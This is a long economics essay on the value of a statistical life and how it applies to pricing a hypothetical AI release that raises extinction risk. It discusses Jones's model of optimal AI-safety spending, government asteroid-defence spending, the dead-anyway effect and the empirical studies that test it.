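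The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued a statistical life at about $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*. In January 2026, in a rule on pollution from gas turbines, the agency announced that it would stop putting a money value on avoided health harms while it considered other techniques. Its reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), was that the old approach made the estimates look more certain than the evidence supported. In the Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution*, critics at Harvard University argue that even a wide range, such as $500 million to $1 billion, is more useful than no estimate.

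For the hypothetical release, the critics have the better argument. The price ranges from $289 billion to $483 billion depending on which US figure is used, a factor of 1.7. The estimate of the added risk could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so a regulator who worries about false certainty should worry much more about the 1 in 10,000 estimate than about the $10 million value of a statistical life.

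### Poorer countries and the whole world

People with less money can give up less of it for safety, so the VSL is lower in poorer countries. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* puts it at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries. For the world, the OECD recommends $2.7 million, an average that gives populous countries more weight.

| VSL used | Price per resident | Price for 340 million residents |
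|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million (US Department of Transportation) | $1,420 | $483 billion |
| $11.7 million (EPA until 2026) | $1,170 | $398 billion |
| $10 million (round figure) | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| $8.5 million (OECD, United States) | $850 | $289 billion |
| $2.7 million (OECD, world) | $270 | $92 billion |
| $1 million (OECD, low- and middle-income countries) | $100 | $34 billion |

The OECD adjusts the VSL between countries by assuming that it rises in proportion to income. A country half as rich as the average for low- and middle-income countries would then have a VSL of about $500,000. The OECD also suggests testing a steeper relationship for poor countries, which would lower this to about $350,000. The uncertainty is large because economists know much less about what people in poorer countries would pay to reduce their risk of death (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019, *Valuing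 Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*).

If the release instead exposed all 8 billion people to the same added risk of 1 in 10,000, it would add 800,000 expected deaths. At $2.7 million each, the price would be about $2.2 trillion. Americans would account for 4% of the deaths but 13% of the price. If the analyst used the US figure of $8.5 million for everyone, the price would be $6.8 trillion.

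The OECD recommends different values for different countries by default, mainly because income affects what people are willing to pay. It allows a single value when countries decide on a policy together or when a policy affects many countries, as with climate change. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is more like the climate case than a national road-safety rule. Different values make sense when a poor country is deciding how to spend its own money, since its people may need clinics more than expensive safety equipment. They are harder to defend when a company in a rich country imposes a risk on people in a poor one, because the company would then pay less for endangering them on account of their poverty.

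### Jones's model of how much to spend

A government facing the whole danger from AI also has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones models this decision in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP by restricting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but the example shows that a society will give up a lot to avoid a risk that many experts consider smaller than the risk from AI.

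His second argument uses a VSL of $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. How much a society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

Since writing the paper, Jones has taken leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

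The model has one person who represents the whole population. She has an income y, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest, c. After a period of several years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as she spends more. If she survives, the rest of her life gives her utility V, which she multiplies by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. She chooses x to maximise

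u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes this condition as −δ′(x) = 1/VSL in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. With a VSL of $10 million, a person should stop spending on safety when another dollar would reduce their risk by less than 1 in 10 million.

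Jones rearranges the condition to show what determines the share of income, s, that she should spend:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the VSL as a multiple of yearly consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 the average American consumes in a year. With a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so the average American should spend a little under 2% of her income on reducing the risk.

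To get more exact results, Jones assumes that spending can eliminate only part of the risk and that each further dollar eliminates less. He then chooses a baseline value for each assumption and, for the most uncertain ones, a range to use in simulations:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk which spending could eliminate | 50% | 0 to 100% |
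| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| VSL | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also assumes that the person discounts the future by 1% a year, that halving her consumption makes each dollar four times as valuable to her, and that she does not care about future generations. Other threats to humanity would lower the discount factor by making her less likely to survive, but he treats these threats as small.

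With the baseline values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes considerably when Jones varies one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
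| One year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations matter as much as two more present populations | 29.5% |

When safety work is more effective, the best budget can be smaller. If spending one year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the baseline case, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

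Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges above. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. He presented the same results in August 2025 and, in the abstract of a book chapter published later that year, again concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he translated this into more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

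### When the best spending is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate test for this is the product of three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years until the danger arrives, and the value of avoiding the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the person should spend nothing.

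In the baseline case, half of a 1% risk is removable. Avoiding that half is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, after Jones allows for discounting and for the years people will already have lived. The test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if only a fifth as much of the risk were removable, the result would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%. A third of the simulations have no spending because the risk is small or money can do little to reduce it.

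However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with a VSL of $10 million. On Jones's assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost about $85,000 a person, but at that VSL a cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000. His recommended programme of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would also cost more than it is worth, at about $134,000 a person for a cut of 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000.

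The model appears to mix two units of time. Avoiding the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP in total, but the model counts that whole sum again in each of the ten years. In his introduction, Jones instead spreads the total over the years of spending. If the model did the same, the test would no longer multiply by ten and would give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The best spending against a 1% risk would then be zero.

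The correction still leaves a case for large spending, but only at a higher risk. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect in the equation as dividing the risk by ten. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best spending is therefore 8.3% of GDP a year for a risk of 5%, 15.8% for 10% and 23.2% for 20%. Below a risk of about 2.4%, it is zero. Someone who accepts the AI Impacts survey's median of 10% as a risk of extinction would still spend heavily. To justify any spending at a risk of 1%, one would need to believe that safety work is more effective than Jones assumes.

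That belief is plausible, at least for the first few billions. Jones suggests in his slides that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify. At $10 million a life, the spending would have to prevent 10,000 expected deaths among 340 million people to be worthwhile, which means lowering a 1% risk to 0.997%. His baseline assumptions imply that it would achieve less than half that reduction. But those assumptions describe spending on the scale of a whole economy, and nobody has measured what the first $100 billion would achieve.

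It also isn't clear what the money should buy. Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. If they are right, most of the loss from reducing the risk is what AI would have provided, such as new medicines, and a safety budget doesn't measure that. Holding back a release causes this kind of loss.

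### The whole risk and one more increment

The VSL can be used to calculate both the total worth spending against a large risk and the price of a small addition to it, but these are different quantities. In the hypothetical country with a baseline risk of 20%, removing the entire risk would be worth $2 million per resident at a constant VSL. Few people could pay that much, so the figure has limited meaning. The release adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, which has a price of $1,000 per resident. Jones's model concerns the total. His figure of $310 billion a year is a budget for reducing all AI risk, while the $340 billion price of the hypothetical release is a one-time amount for adding a little risk, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

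In Jones's model, the optimal amount to spend rises with the risk because he assumes that a given amount of money eliminates a given fraction of it. A programme that eliminates a tenth of the removable risk saves ten times as many expected lives when that risk is ten times as great. Each dollar therefore buys more safety when the baseline risk is high, but the value of each unit of safety in the model is no higher.

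In the model, the value of a unit of risk reduction can even fall when the risk is high. It equals βV/u′(c), the discounted value of the future divided by the value of a dollar today, so it doesn't depend directly on the risk of catastrophe. With Jones's baseline assumptions, removing 1 in 10,000 from the risk is worth about $680 to a person who spends nothing on safety, which is less than $1,000 because the danger lies ten years away. With a 20% risk and the corrected units, she already spends 23.2% of her income on safety. She has less left for everything else, so removing another 1 in 10,000 is worth only about $400 to her. The dead-anyway effect can't offset this drop, because the catastrophe strikes only at the end of the period, after she has enjoyed that period's consumption.

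Confusing the two quantities can also make a single release look much more important than it is. In September 2026, the economist Justin Wolfers brought Jones's work to a wider audience through his newsletter, Platypus Economics, and argued that the United States should spend far more on AI safety than it does. Jones is a friend of his, and Wolfers told readers about Jones's leave at Anthropic. In a follow-up post, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, he considered whether slowing AI down would cost investors too much, and argued that a loss of trillions of dollars is small compared with stakes in the quadrillions or quintillions.

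The VSL supports Wolfers's order of magnitude for the whole danger, since 340 million lives at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion. But a decision about one release changes only the probability of losing those lives. If a release adds one ten-thousandth to that probability, the expected loss rises by $340 billion, which is less than the trillions he dismisses. An investor loss of $1 trillion would be worthwhile if it removed a full percentage point of risk, which is worth $34 trillion, but not if it only prevented that release. Wolfers also thinks the benefits of AI could be as large as the dangers, but a decision about one release should count only the benefits that release would bring forward or make possible. Jones's separate model of growth against risk compares the benefits and dangers of AI as a whole.

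### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Governments don't behave as Jones's model recommends, even against a danger they understand much better than AI risk. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a reply to Jones, looks at US spending on protection from asteroids. A large asteroid impact, like an AI catastrophe, could kill everyone, and one country's efforts to prevent either also protect other countries.

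The US space agency NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015. In 2022 its DART mission showed that a spacecraft could change the path of an asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier estimates the value of life that this spending implies:

1. An asteroid that might end civilisation has a chance of about 1 in 700,000 a year of striking the Earth. A smaller one that could kill a great many people in one area has a chance of about 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of landing in the United States if it does strike. Together, these give a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million.
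2. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, which removes about 12 in a million over ten years.
3. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths prevented.
4. A generous estimate of the total cost is $3 billion, or about $0.75 million for each death prevented.

She compares this with the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a danger ten years away. At $0.75 million a life, the price of the hypothetical release would be only $25.5 billion, or $75 per resident.

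Some of her assumptions make the figure too low. She counts the smaller asteroid as killing the whole US population, although it would destroy something closer to a city. Counting only the asteroids that threaten civilisation, and assuming they kill everyone, raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. Another assumption makes the figure too high, because she treats the protection as permanent but counts only ten years of it. Either way, the figure stays far below $7.5 million.

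A low cost per life doesn't prove that a government places a low value on life, though, because it may have paid less than it was willing to. Airbags also cost $1.2 million for each death they prevent, but that doesn't mean US regulators value a life at only that much. Chevalier's calculation assumes that further spending on asteroids would have been as effective as the actual spending. If DART was the only cheap and useful step available, a government with a VSL of $10 million might also have stopped there.

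The history suggests there were other useful steps. In 2005, Congress required NASA to find and track at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first provided hardly any money. So Chevalier is probably right that the United States spent too little by its own standards, even though $0.75 million is an unreliable measure of how much it values a life.

She offers three explanations. One is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, but opinion polls make this unlikely. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9% of US adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence, and 60% wanted it to be the agency's highest priority. The survey didn't ask what people would give up for asteroid defence, so it shows that they care but not how much. A stronger reason for doubt is that spending rose sharply after 2015, although neither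 the danger from asteroids nor people's attitude to extinction had obviously changed.

Chevalier also suggests that the public may not understand small probabilities well enough to demand the right amount of protection. This explanation fits the delay better, since politicians would be expected to pass a law without funding it if their voters approved of the goal but couldn't tell whether anyone was pursuing it. In February 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that one asteroid would hit the Earth at 3%. The government kept asteroid spending in its 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. This is consistent with the public responding to vivid dangers, but one scare is weak evidence. Voters would find it even harder to judge spending on AI, because experts can calculate an asteroid's path but disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of more than a hundred.

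Her remaining explanation is free riding, in which each country leaves others to pay for protection that benefits everyone. This explains other countries' spending better than that of the United States. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. But she calculated her figure of $0.75 million from US spending and US lives alone, so even a US government that valued only American lives should have spent more. It also had little reason to expect other countries to do the work, since NASA pays for most of it.

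Free riding is a more serious obstacle for AI. Deflecting an asteroid costs other countries nothing, but a country that restricts AI gives up economic benefits that its rivals can still pursue. Chevalier warns that other countries might even take more risks in response, particularly poorer ones that need the income more. Jones notes that AI companies face the same problem.

None of these explanations for why governments fail to buy protection is a good reason to lower the price of the hypothetical release from $340 billion to $25.5 billion. Residents value their lives just as much when voters misjudge small risks or countries wait for one another to pay. But these failures do make a government less likely to refuse the release when it should according to the calculation.

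## Why people already in danger may pay more for safety

A patient who may not live to spend her money loses less by giving it up, so she may pay more for safety. Pratt and Zeckhauser named this the dead-anyway effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), although other economists had described it in the 1970s. The size of the effect depends on how likely she is to die and how much she values leaving money behind, for example to her children.

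### The size of the dead-anyway effect

Suppose a person faces a danger that threatens only her. Her wealth is w and her chance of dying is p. Her utility is u(w) if she lives and v(w) if she dies, which can be above zero if she cares what her heirs receive. Her expected utility is

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w).

Cutting her risk by a small amount d raises this by d × [u(w) − v(w)], because it moves a probability of d from death to life. Paying a small sum m lowers it by m times her expected marginal utility of money, which is the value of a dollar averaged over life and death:

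(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w).

Here u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar if she lives, and v′(w) is its utility if she dies. The most she will pay is the sum at which the loss equals the gain. Since the value of a statistical life (VSL) is m divided by d,

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)].

The baseline risk p appears only in the denominator of the VSL, which is the average value of a dollar across life and death, weighted by their probabilities. A higher p doesn't change how much better life is than death, but it gives more weight to the value of a dollar after death. If a dollar is worth less after death than in life, the average falls and the VSL rises.

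If money is worthless to a person after death, her value of a statistical life (VSL) is 1/(1 − p) times what it would be with no danger, where p is her baseline risk of death. The table gives this multiplier for several baseline risks, both for people like her and for people who place some value on money after death.

| Value of a dollar after death | 1% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
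| Nothing | 1.01 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Half its value in life | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| Its full value in life | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One and a half times its value in life | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The dead-anyway effect is large for a dying patient but modest at a baseline risk of 20%. With a VSL of $10 million for people in no danger, removing a risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,010 to someone with a baseline risk of 1% and at most $1,250 to someone at 20%. For 340 million people each facing a separate danger of this kind, the totals would be $343 billion and $425 billion, a difference of $82 billion. Switching between the OECD's VSL for the United States and the Department of Transportation's changes the price of the hypothetical release by more than twice that amount.

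Even an increase of 25% assumes that the danger comes before she can spend the money. Suppose instead that the 20% risk is spread evenly over twenty years and that she would spend the money evenly over the same period. On average, she then has about a 10% chance of dying before she can spend a given dollar, so the danger reduces that dollar's expected value by only about a tenth. Most estimates of AI risk cover decades, so the smaller adjustment is more realistic for them.

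### Russian roulette and the certainty effect

Many people's intuitions about risk contradict the formula. In a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed in 1979, a person must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can first pay to remove one bullet. People tend to value removing the only bullet more than removing one of four.

For a rational person with no heirs, it should be the other way round. Removing one of four bullets raises her chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6. If death has a utility of zero, she should accept up to a one-third loss in the utility of living, because

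3/6 × 2/3 = 2/6.

Removing the only bullet raises a Russian roulette player's chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so she should accept a loss of only one-sixth of her utility. If her utility were proportional to her wealth, she would pay a sixth of her money to remove that bullet, but a third to remove one bullet of four. In the four-bullet game, three bullets remain after she pays, so she has an even chance of dying and never missing the money.

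Pratt and Zeckhauser attribute the usual answer to the certainty effect, people's tendency to value a change in probability more when it makes an outcome certain or impossible. For example, people tend to value cutting the risk of death from 10% to zero more than cutting it from 30% to 20%.

The certainty effect should not change the price of the hypothetical release, because stopping the release would still leave a risk of 1% or 20%. But the effect can distort the surveys that economists use. If researchers ask some people what they would pay to eliminate a small risk and others what they would pay to reduce a large one, the first group may offer more simply because their risk would be gone entirely.

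### The high-payment effect

The formula gives what someone would pay for a very small cut in risk. Someone who buys a large cut becomes noticeably poorer, so each remaining dollar matters more to her. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect, and it lowers what people in great danger will pay for further safety.

In their example, a person has wealth of 50, in any unit of money. Her utility is 10 + 5 ln(w) if she lives and ln(w) if she dies, so a dollar is worth a fifth as much to her after death. Her chance of dying is 0.25, and she can buy a reduction to 0.1875. The most she will pay, m, leaves her expected utility unchanged:

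0.1875 × ln(50 − m) + 0.8125 × [10 + 5 ln(50 − m)] = 0.25 × ln(50) + 0.75 × [10 + 5 ln(50)].

The solution is m = 15.7, so she would pay 31% of her wealth to cut her risk of death by 6.25 percentage points. Paying lowers her VSL by about 40%, from about 321 to about 195. Most of the drop comes from her having nearly a third less money, and only a small part comes from her lower risk of death.

To see which effect is stronger, Pratt and Zeckhauser keep the number of expected deaths at one and change how many people share the danger. At one extreme, a single person faces certain death. At the other, 100 people each face a 1% risk. With the same utility function, the groups would pay these totals:

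| Share of the risk removed | One person facing certain death | 100 people at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 48.0 | 64.1 |
| One sixth | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| One tenth | 42.0 | 25.8 |

When the programme removes a tenth of the risk, the dead-anyway effect dominates, and the person facing certain death pays more than the 100 people together. When it removes a quarter, she would like to pay more than they do but has only 50. When it removes a sixth, the total payment is highest in an intermediate case, where each person at risk has about a 73% chance of dying.

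Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, find a similar turning point with a different utility function. In their example, 50 people will die and a programme would save 20 of them. If only those 50 people are at risk, each would pay all their wealth for the programme, so together they would pay 50 times one person's wealth. The total rises to about 53 times if 60 people share the danger, then falls towards 40 times as more people share it.

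The high-payment effect barely matters for a single small addition to risk, because a payment of $1,000 is a small part of most Americans' lifetime wealth. It matters when people have already spent heavily on safety. In Jones's model, for example, a large safety budget lowers the VSL of a person facing a 20% risk.

Private precautions can have the same result. *Willingness to Pay for Environmental Health Risk Reductions*, a review by Dockins, Maguire and Simon (2006) for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes a model by the economists Liu and Neilson in which people respond to greater danger by buying more protection for themselves. This leaves them with less money for any further protection the government might offer. Their willingness to pay (WTP) for that further protection can rise or fall as the baseline risk increases, depending on how well the private precautions work.

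Measuring the harm of a release by willingness to accept (WTA) reverses the wealth effect, because residents who accept compensation become richer, whereas people who pay for safety become poorer. Each further dollar then means less to the residents, so they ask for more. Hammitt and Treich show that the greater danger and the greater wealth both raise the price of the next unit of risk in this case.

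### Bequests, life insurance and annuities

The dead-anyway effect depends on people valuing money less if they die than if they survive, which isn't true of everyone. A parent with small children and few savings may value a dollar more if she dies, because her family would lose her income.

Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, separate the wealth a person can leave to her heirs from the wealth that disappears when she dies, such as future earnings. Suppose a mother has $100,000 in savings and $400,000 in future earnings, and can't buy life insurance. Her utility is logarithmic, and she gives her heirs' consumption half the weight of her own. If she lives, she has $500,000, and another dollar adds 1/500,000 to her utility. If she dies, her heirs have $100,000, and another dollar adds half of 1/100,000, or 1/200,000. An extra dollar is therefore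 worth two and a half times as much to her if she dies, so her VSL falls as her baseline risk rises. At a baseline risk of 20%, it is 23% lower than at zero risk.

Breyer and Felder call this the constrained-bequest effect, because it arises when a person can't leave her heirs as much as she would like. They suggest that state pensions make it more common. A pension is valuable while its owner lives, but she can't leave it to her children.

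Life insurance lets a person move money from the case where she lives to the case where she dies. If she could buy as much as she liked at a fair price, she would keep buying until a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases, and the dead-anyway effect would vanish. A higher risk would still lower her VSL, because insurance would cost more and leave her poorer.

A person without heirs wants to move money in the opposite direction, to the case where she survives. She can do this by buying an annuity, which pays an income for as long as she lives. At a fair price, each $100 pays $101 if she survives a 1% risk and $125 if she survives a 20% risk, because the survivors share the money of those who die. A higher risk therefore makes her richer if she lives, so a dollar matters less to her and her VSL rises. With logarithmic utility and all her wealth in the annuity, this raises her VSL by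 almost exactly as much as the dead-anyway effect does.

For people who don't want to leave a bequest, Breyer and Felder find that the VSL rises with risk whether or not such markets exist. For people with heirs, the VSL can rise or fall as risk increases. Life insurance purchases are some evidence that money matters more to buyers after death, but Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that tax advantages may lead some people to buy more insurance than they need.

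These results concern a death that leaves the rest of the family alive, unlike a catastrophe that kills the heirs too.

### Other risks to health and wealth

A person's total risk of death usually has several causes, and a safety measure addresses only one of them. A patient with both heart disease and cancer gains less from a heart treatment if the cancer may kill her anyway. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, background risks like the cancer lower the VSL. The reduction can be substantial for a large background risk but is negligible for a small one.

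Let q be the background risk, the chance that something other than heart disease kills her. A small cut d in the risk from heart disease saves her life with probability (1 − q)d, so the benefit shrinks as q grows. The cost of paying shrinks too, because she may not live to use the money. If money is worthless to her after death, the two reductions cancel and the background risk doesn't change her willingness to pay (WTP). If a dollar after death is worth half as much as in life, a background risk of 20% lowers her WTP by 11%. If it is worth the same, her WTP falls by the full 20%. Dockins and colleagues describe this drop in WTP as a "why bother" effect, the opposite of the dead-anyway effect.

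The calculation assumes that a person must survive each danger separately, so she multiplies her chances of surviving each one. If she instead thinks of the dangers as alternative ways to die and adds up the risks, a cut in one risk raises her chance of survival by the same amount whatever the other risks are. The economists Evans and Smith tested both ways of thinking on data from an American survey of health and retirement. Dockins and colleagues report that neither described all respondents, and that the better description seemed to vary between demographic groups.

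Uncertainty about money also lowers the VSL. Someone who may lose her savings has a reason to keep money in reserve instead of spending it on safety. Suppose her wealth will be either half or one and a half times its expected amount, with equal probability, and her utility is logarithmic. On average, another dollar is worth a third more to her than if she had the expected amount for certain, so her VSL is about a quarter lower. This reduction could offset the whole dead-anyway effect at a baseline risk of 20%. People who fear both losing their jobs to AI and being killed by it might therefore pay less for safety than their fear of death alone would suggest.

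### Tests of whether people in more danger pay more

The theory is hard to test with wage studies, which have the best data but mostly cover workers with a very low risk of dying on the job. If a worker's yearly risk doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the dead-anyway effect raises the VSL by about one hundredth of one percent, far too little for any study to detect. Researchers need to study people in much greater danger, but those people also tend to be older, sicker or poorer, which can also change their WTP.

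An early test found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Value of Risk Changes*, first published in 1987, Smith and Desvousges (2022) asked a representative sample of suburban Boston households to value reductions in their risk of exposure to hazardous waste. The value of a given change fell as the baseline risk rose. Besides the probabilities, the answers depended on whether the risk was rising or falling and whether people felt entitled to safety.

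Horowitz and Carson (1993), in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, called earlier results mixed and tried a different method. They asked members of two American parent-teacher associations to rank eight hazards, such as radon and car exhaust, as priorities for $50 million a year in government spending on reducing risk. They also asked them to rank the hazards by current deaths, deaths they expected in twenty years, and danger to themselves. In the two surveys, which had 68 and 104 complete responses, people preferred to reduce the hazards they considered more dangerous.

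An alternative explanation is that people expect the same money to save more lives where more people are dying. Horowitz and Carson asked about this, and the preference for tackling larger risks remained after they accounted for the answers. But rankings are a rough way to measure such expectations, so they may still explain part of the preference. The study is also weak evidence for the dead-anyway effect, which arises because people's own money is worth less to them when they may die, since respondents were choosing how to spend the government's money.

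Dockins and colleagues describe a more direct test from 2003, in which Smith and Evans estimated the VSL from wages and let it vary with workers' general risk of death. Smith and Evans couldn't see what workers knew about their own health, so they treated a death after the survey as a sign of health threats the worker may have known about when choosing a job. The results generally supported the dead-anyway effect, but Smith and Evans didn't consider their estimate of its size reliable.

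Surveys of older and sicker people have produced mixed results. In a study of 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, willingness to pay for a lower risk of death varied little with health, although people with cancer would pay more. A later analysis combined this survey with one in the United States. Researchers had told respondents the average risk for people of their age and sex, then asked what they would pay to reduce it by 1 or 5 in 1,000. Americans who had recently been in hospital or an emergency room with a heart or lung condition would pay 63% more than others, but Canadians showed no such difference. In the combined sample, people aged 70 or over would pay 25% less than younger people, despite their higher risk of death. They also had fewer years to gain, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk.

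Using data from a large panel study, Breyer and Grabka found no significant link between the marginal utility of wealth and signs of a higher risk of death, such as age and recent hospital stays. If people in danger don't value money less, the dead-anyway effect doesn't raise their willingness to pay for safety.

The strongest recent result against the theory concerns illness rather than death. Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, analysed a survey of 2,211 American parents. Each parent coloured squares on a grid of 100 to show their chance of getting heart disease before age 75. After receiving information about the disease, they put their own risk at 34% on average. The researchers then offered them a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the risk by 10% or 70%, for between $10 and $160 a year.

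The parents would pay about the same for a given percentage cut in risk, whatever their baseline. Removing one chance in 100 was therefore worth about $23 a year to them at a baseline of 10%, $12 at 20% and less than $5 at 50%. Lowering the baseline by 40% raised this value by nearly 70%.

This decline is much steeper than the formula can easily explain. For WTP to be exactly inversely proportional to the baseline risk, money would have to be worthless to people while they were healthy. A more ordinary explanation is that many respondents paid little attention to how much the vaccine reduced the risk. A vaccine that prevented 70% of the risk offered seven times as much protection as one that prevented 10%, but the share of parents who would buy it for themselves rose only from 30% to 48%. If people offer similar sums for a vaccine however much risk it prevents, those with a high baseline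 will appear to pay less per unit of risk. The researchers did show each parent how many squares the vaccine would remove, so inattention may not explain the whole result.

Gerking and colleagues also suggest that people at high risk of heart disease may pay less for a vaccine because they can reduce their risk in other ways, such as eating better or exercising. If those precautions work best for people at high risk, this would be a good reason for WTP to fall as heart disease risk rises. It applies less to an AI catastrophe, against which an ordinary person can take few precautions.

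*The effect of health status on willingness to pay*, a study of a large sample of the general population, found that demand for a programme against an illness is higher among people who think they are likely to get that illness and lower among people who expect to suffer from other illnesses. This fits the idea that escaping one danger is worth less to a person who also faces others.

Gerking and colleagues list four earlier studies in which willingness to pay falls as the baseline risk rises, three in which it rises and two in which it doesn't change. In 2006, Dockins and colleagues found the evidence for the dead-anyway effect only suggestive. Dickie, Adamowicz and colleagues still called the findings conflicting in *Risk Perception, Learning, and Willingness to Pay to Reduce Heart Disease Risk* (2022). The count is weak evidence about which side is right, because the studies cover both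 death and illness and the predicted effect is small in most of them.

An analyst pricing a private 20% risk of death therefore has no measured correction to apply. A reasonable range of multipliers to test is from about 0.8, for a parent who can't leave enough to her children, to 1.25, for a person without heirs.

### Spending public money

Even if people in danger would pay more for safety, a government shouldn't necessarily spend more on them. A dying patient who spends her savings on a small chance of recovery gives up money that is worth little to her, but taxpayers' money keeps its full value. Hammitt and Treich note that spending therefore has a low private cost for such a patient but not a low cost to society.

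This example assumes that people have no heirs and a VSL of $10 million when they are in no danger. One programme would reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 1,000 patients who have a 90% chance of dying. Another would do the same for each of 10,000 healthy people. The patients' VSL is ten times as high, so each would pay about $10,000, while each healthy person would pay about $1,000. Each group would therefore pay about $10 million in total, but the programme for healthy people would prevent one expected death and the one for patients only a tenth of one.

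Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what rule people would choose before they knew how rich they would be or how much danger they would face. This is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment about choosing the rules of society. Someone who might turn out to be either a patient or a healthy person, with the same wealth and the same amount to gain from survival in both cases, would want the money spent where it saved the most lives.

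The corresponding correction has two steps. The analyst multiplies each person's WTP by her own expected marginal utility of money, which turns it back into a gain in utility. The analyst then divides by the average expected marginal utility, calculated before anyone knows their risk:

corrected WTP = WTP × (her expected marginal utility of money / the average before anyone knows their risk).

Suppose half the population will have a 1% risk and half a 39% risk, an average of 20%, and money is again worthless after death. Their uncorrected VSLs are $10.1 million and $16.4 million. A dollar keeps 99% of its value for the safer group, 61% for the other, and 80% on average. Multiplying $10.1 million by 0.99/0.80 gives $12.5 million, and so does multiplying $16.4 million by 0.61/0.80. The correction removes the difference between the groups but keeps the effect of the average risk.

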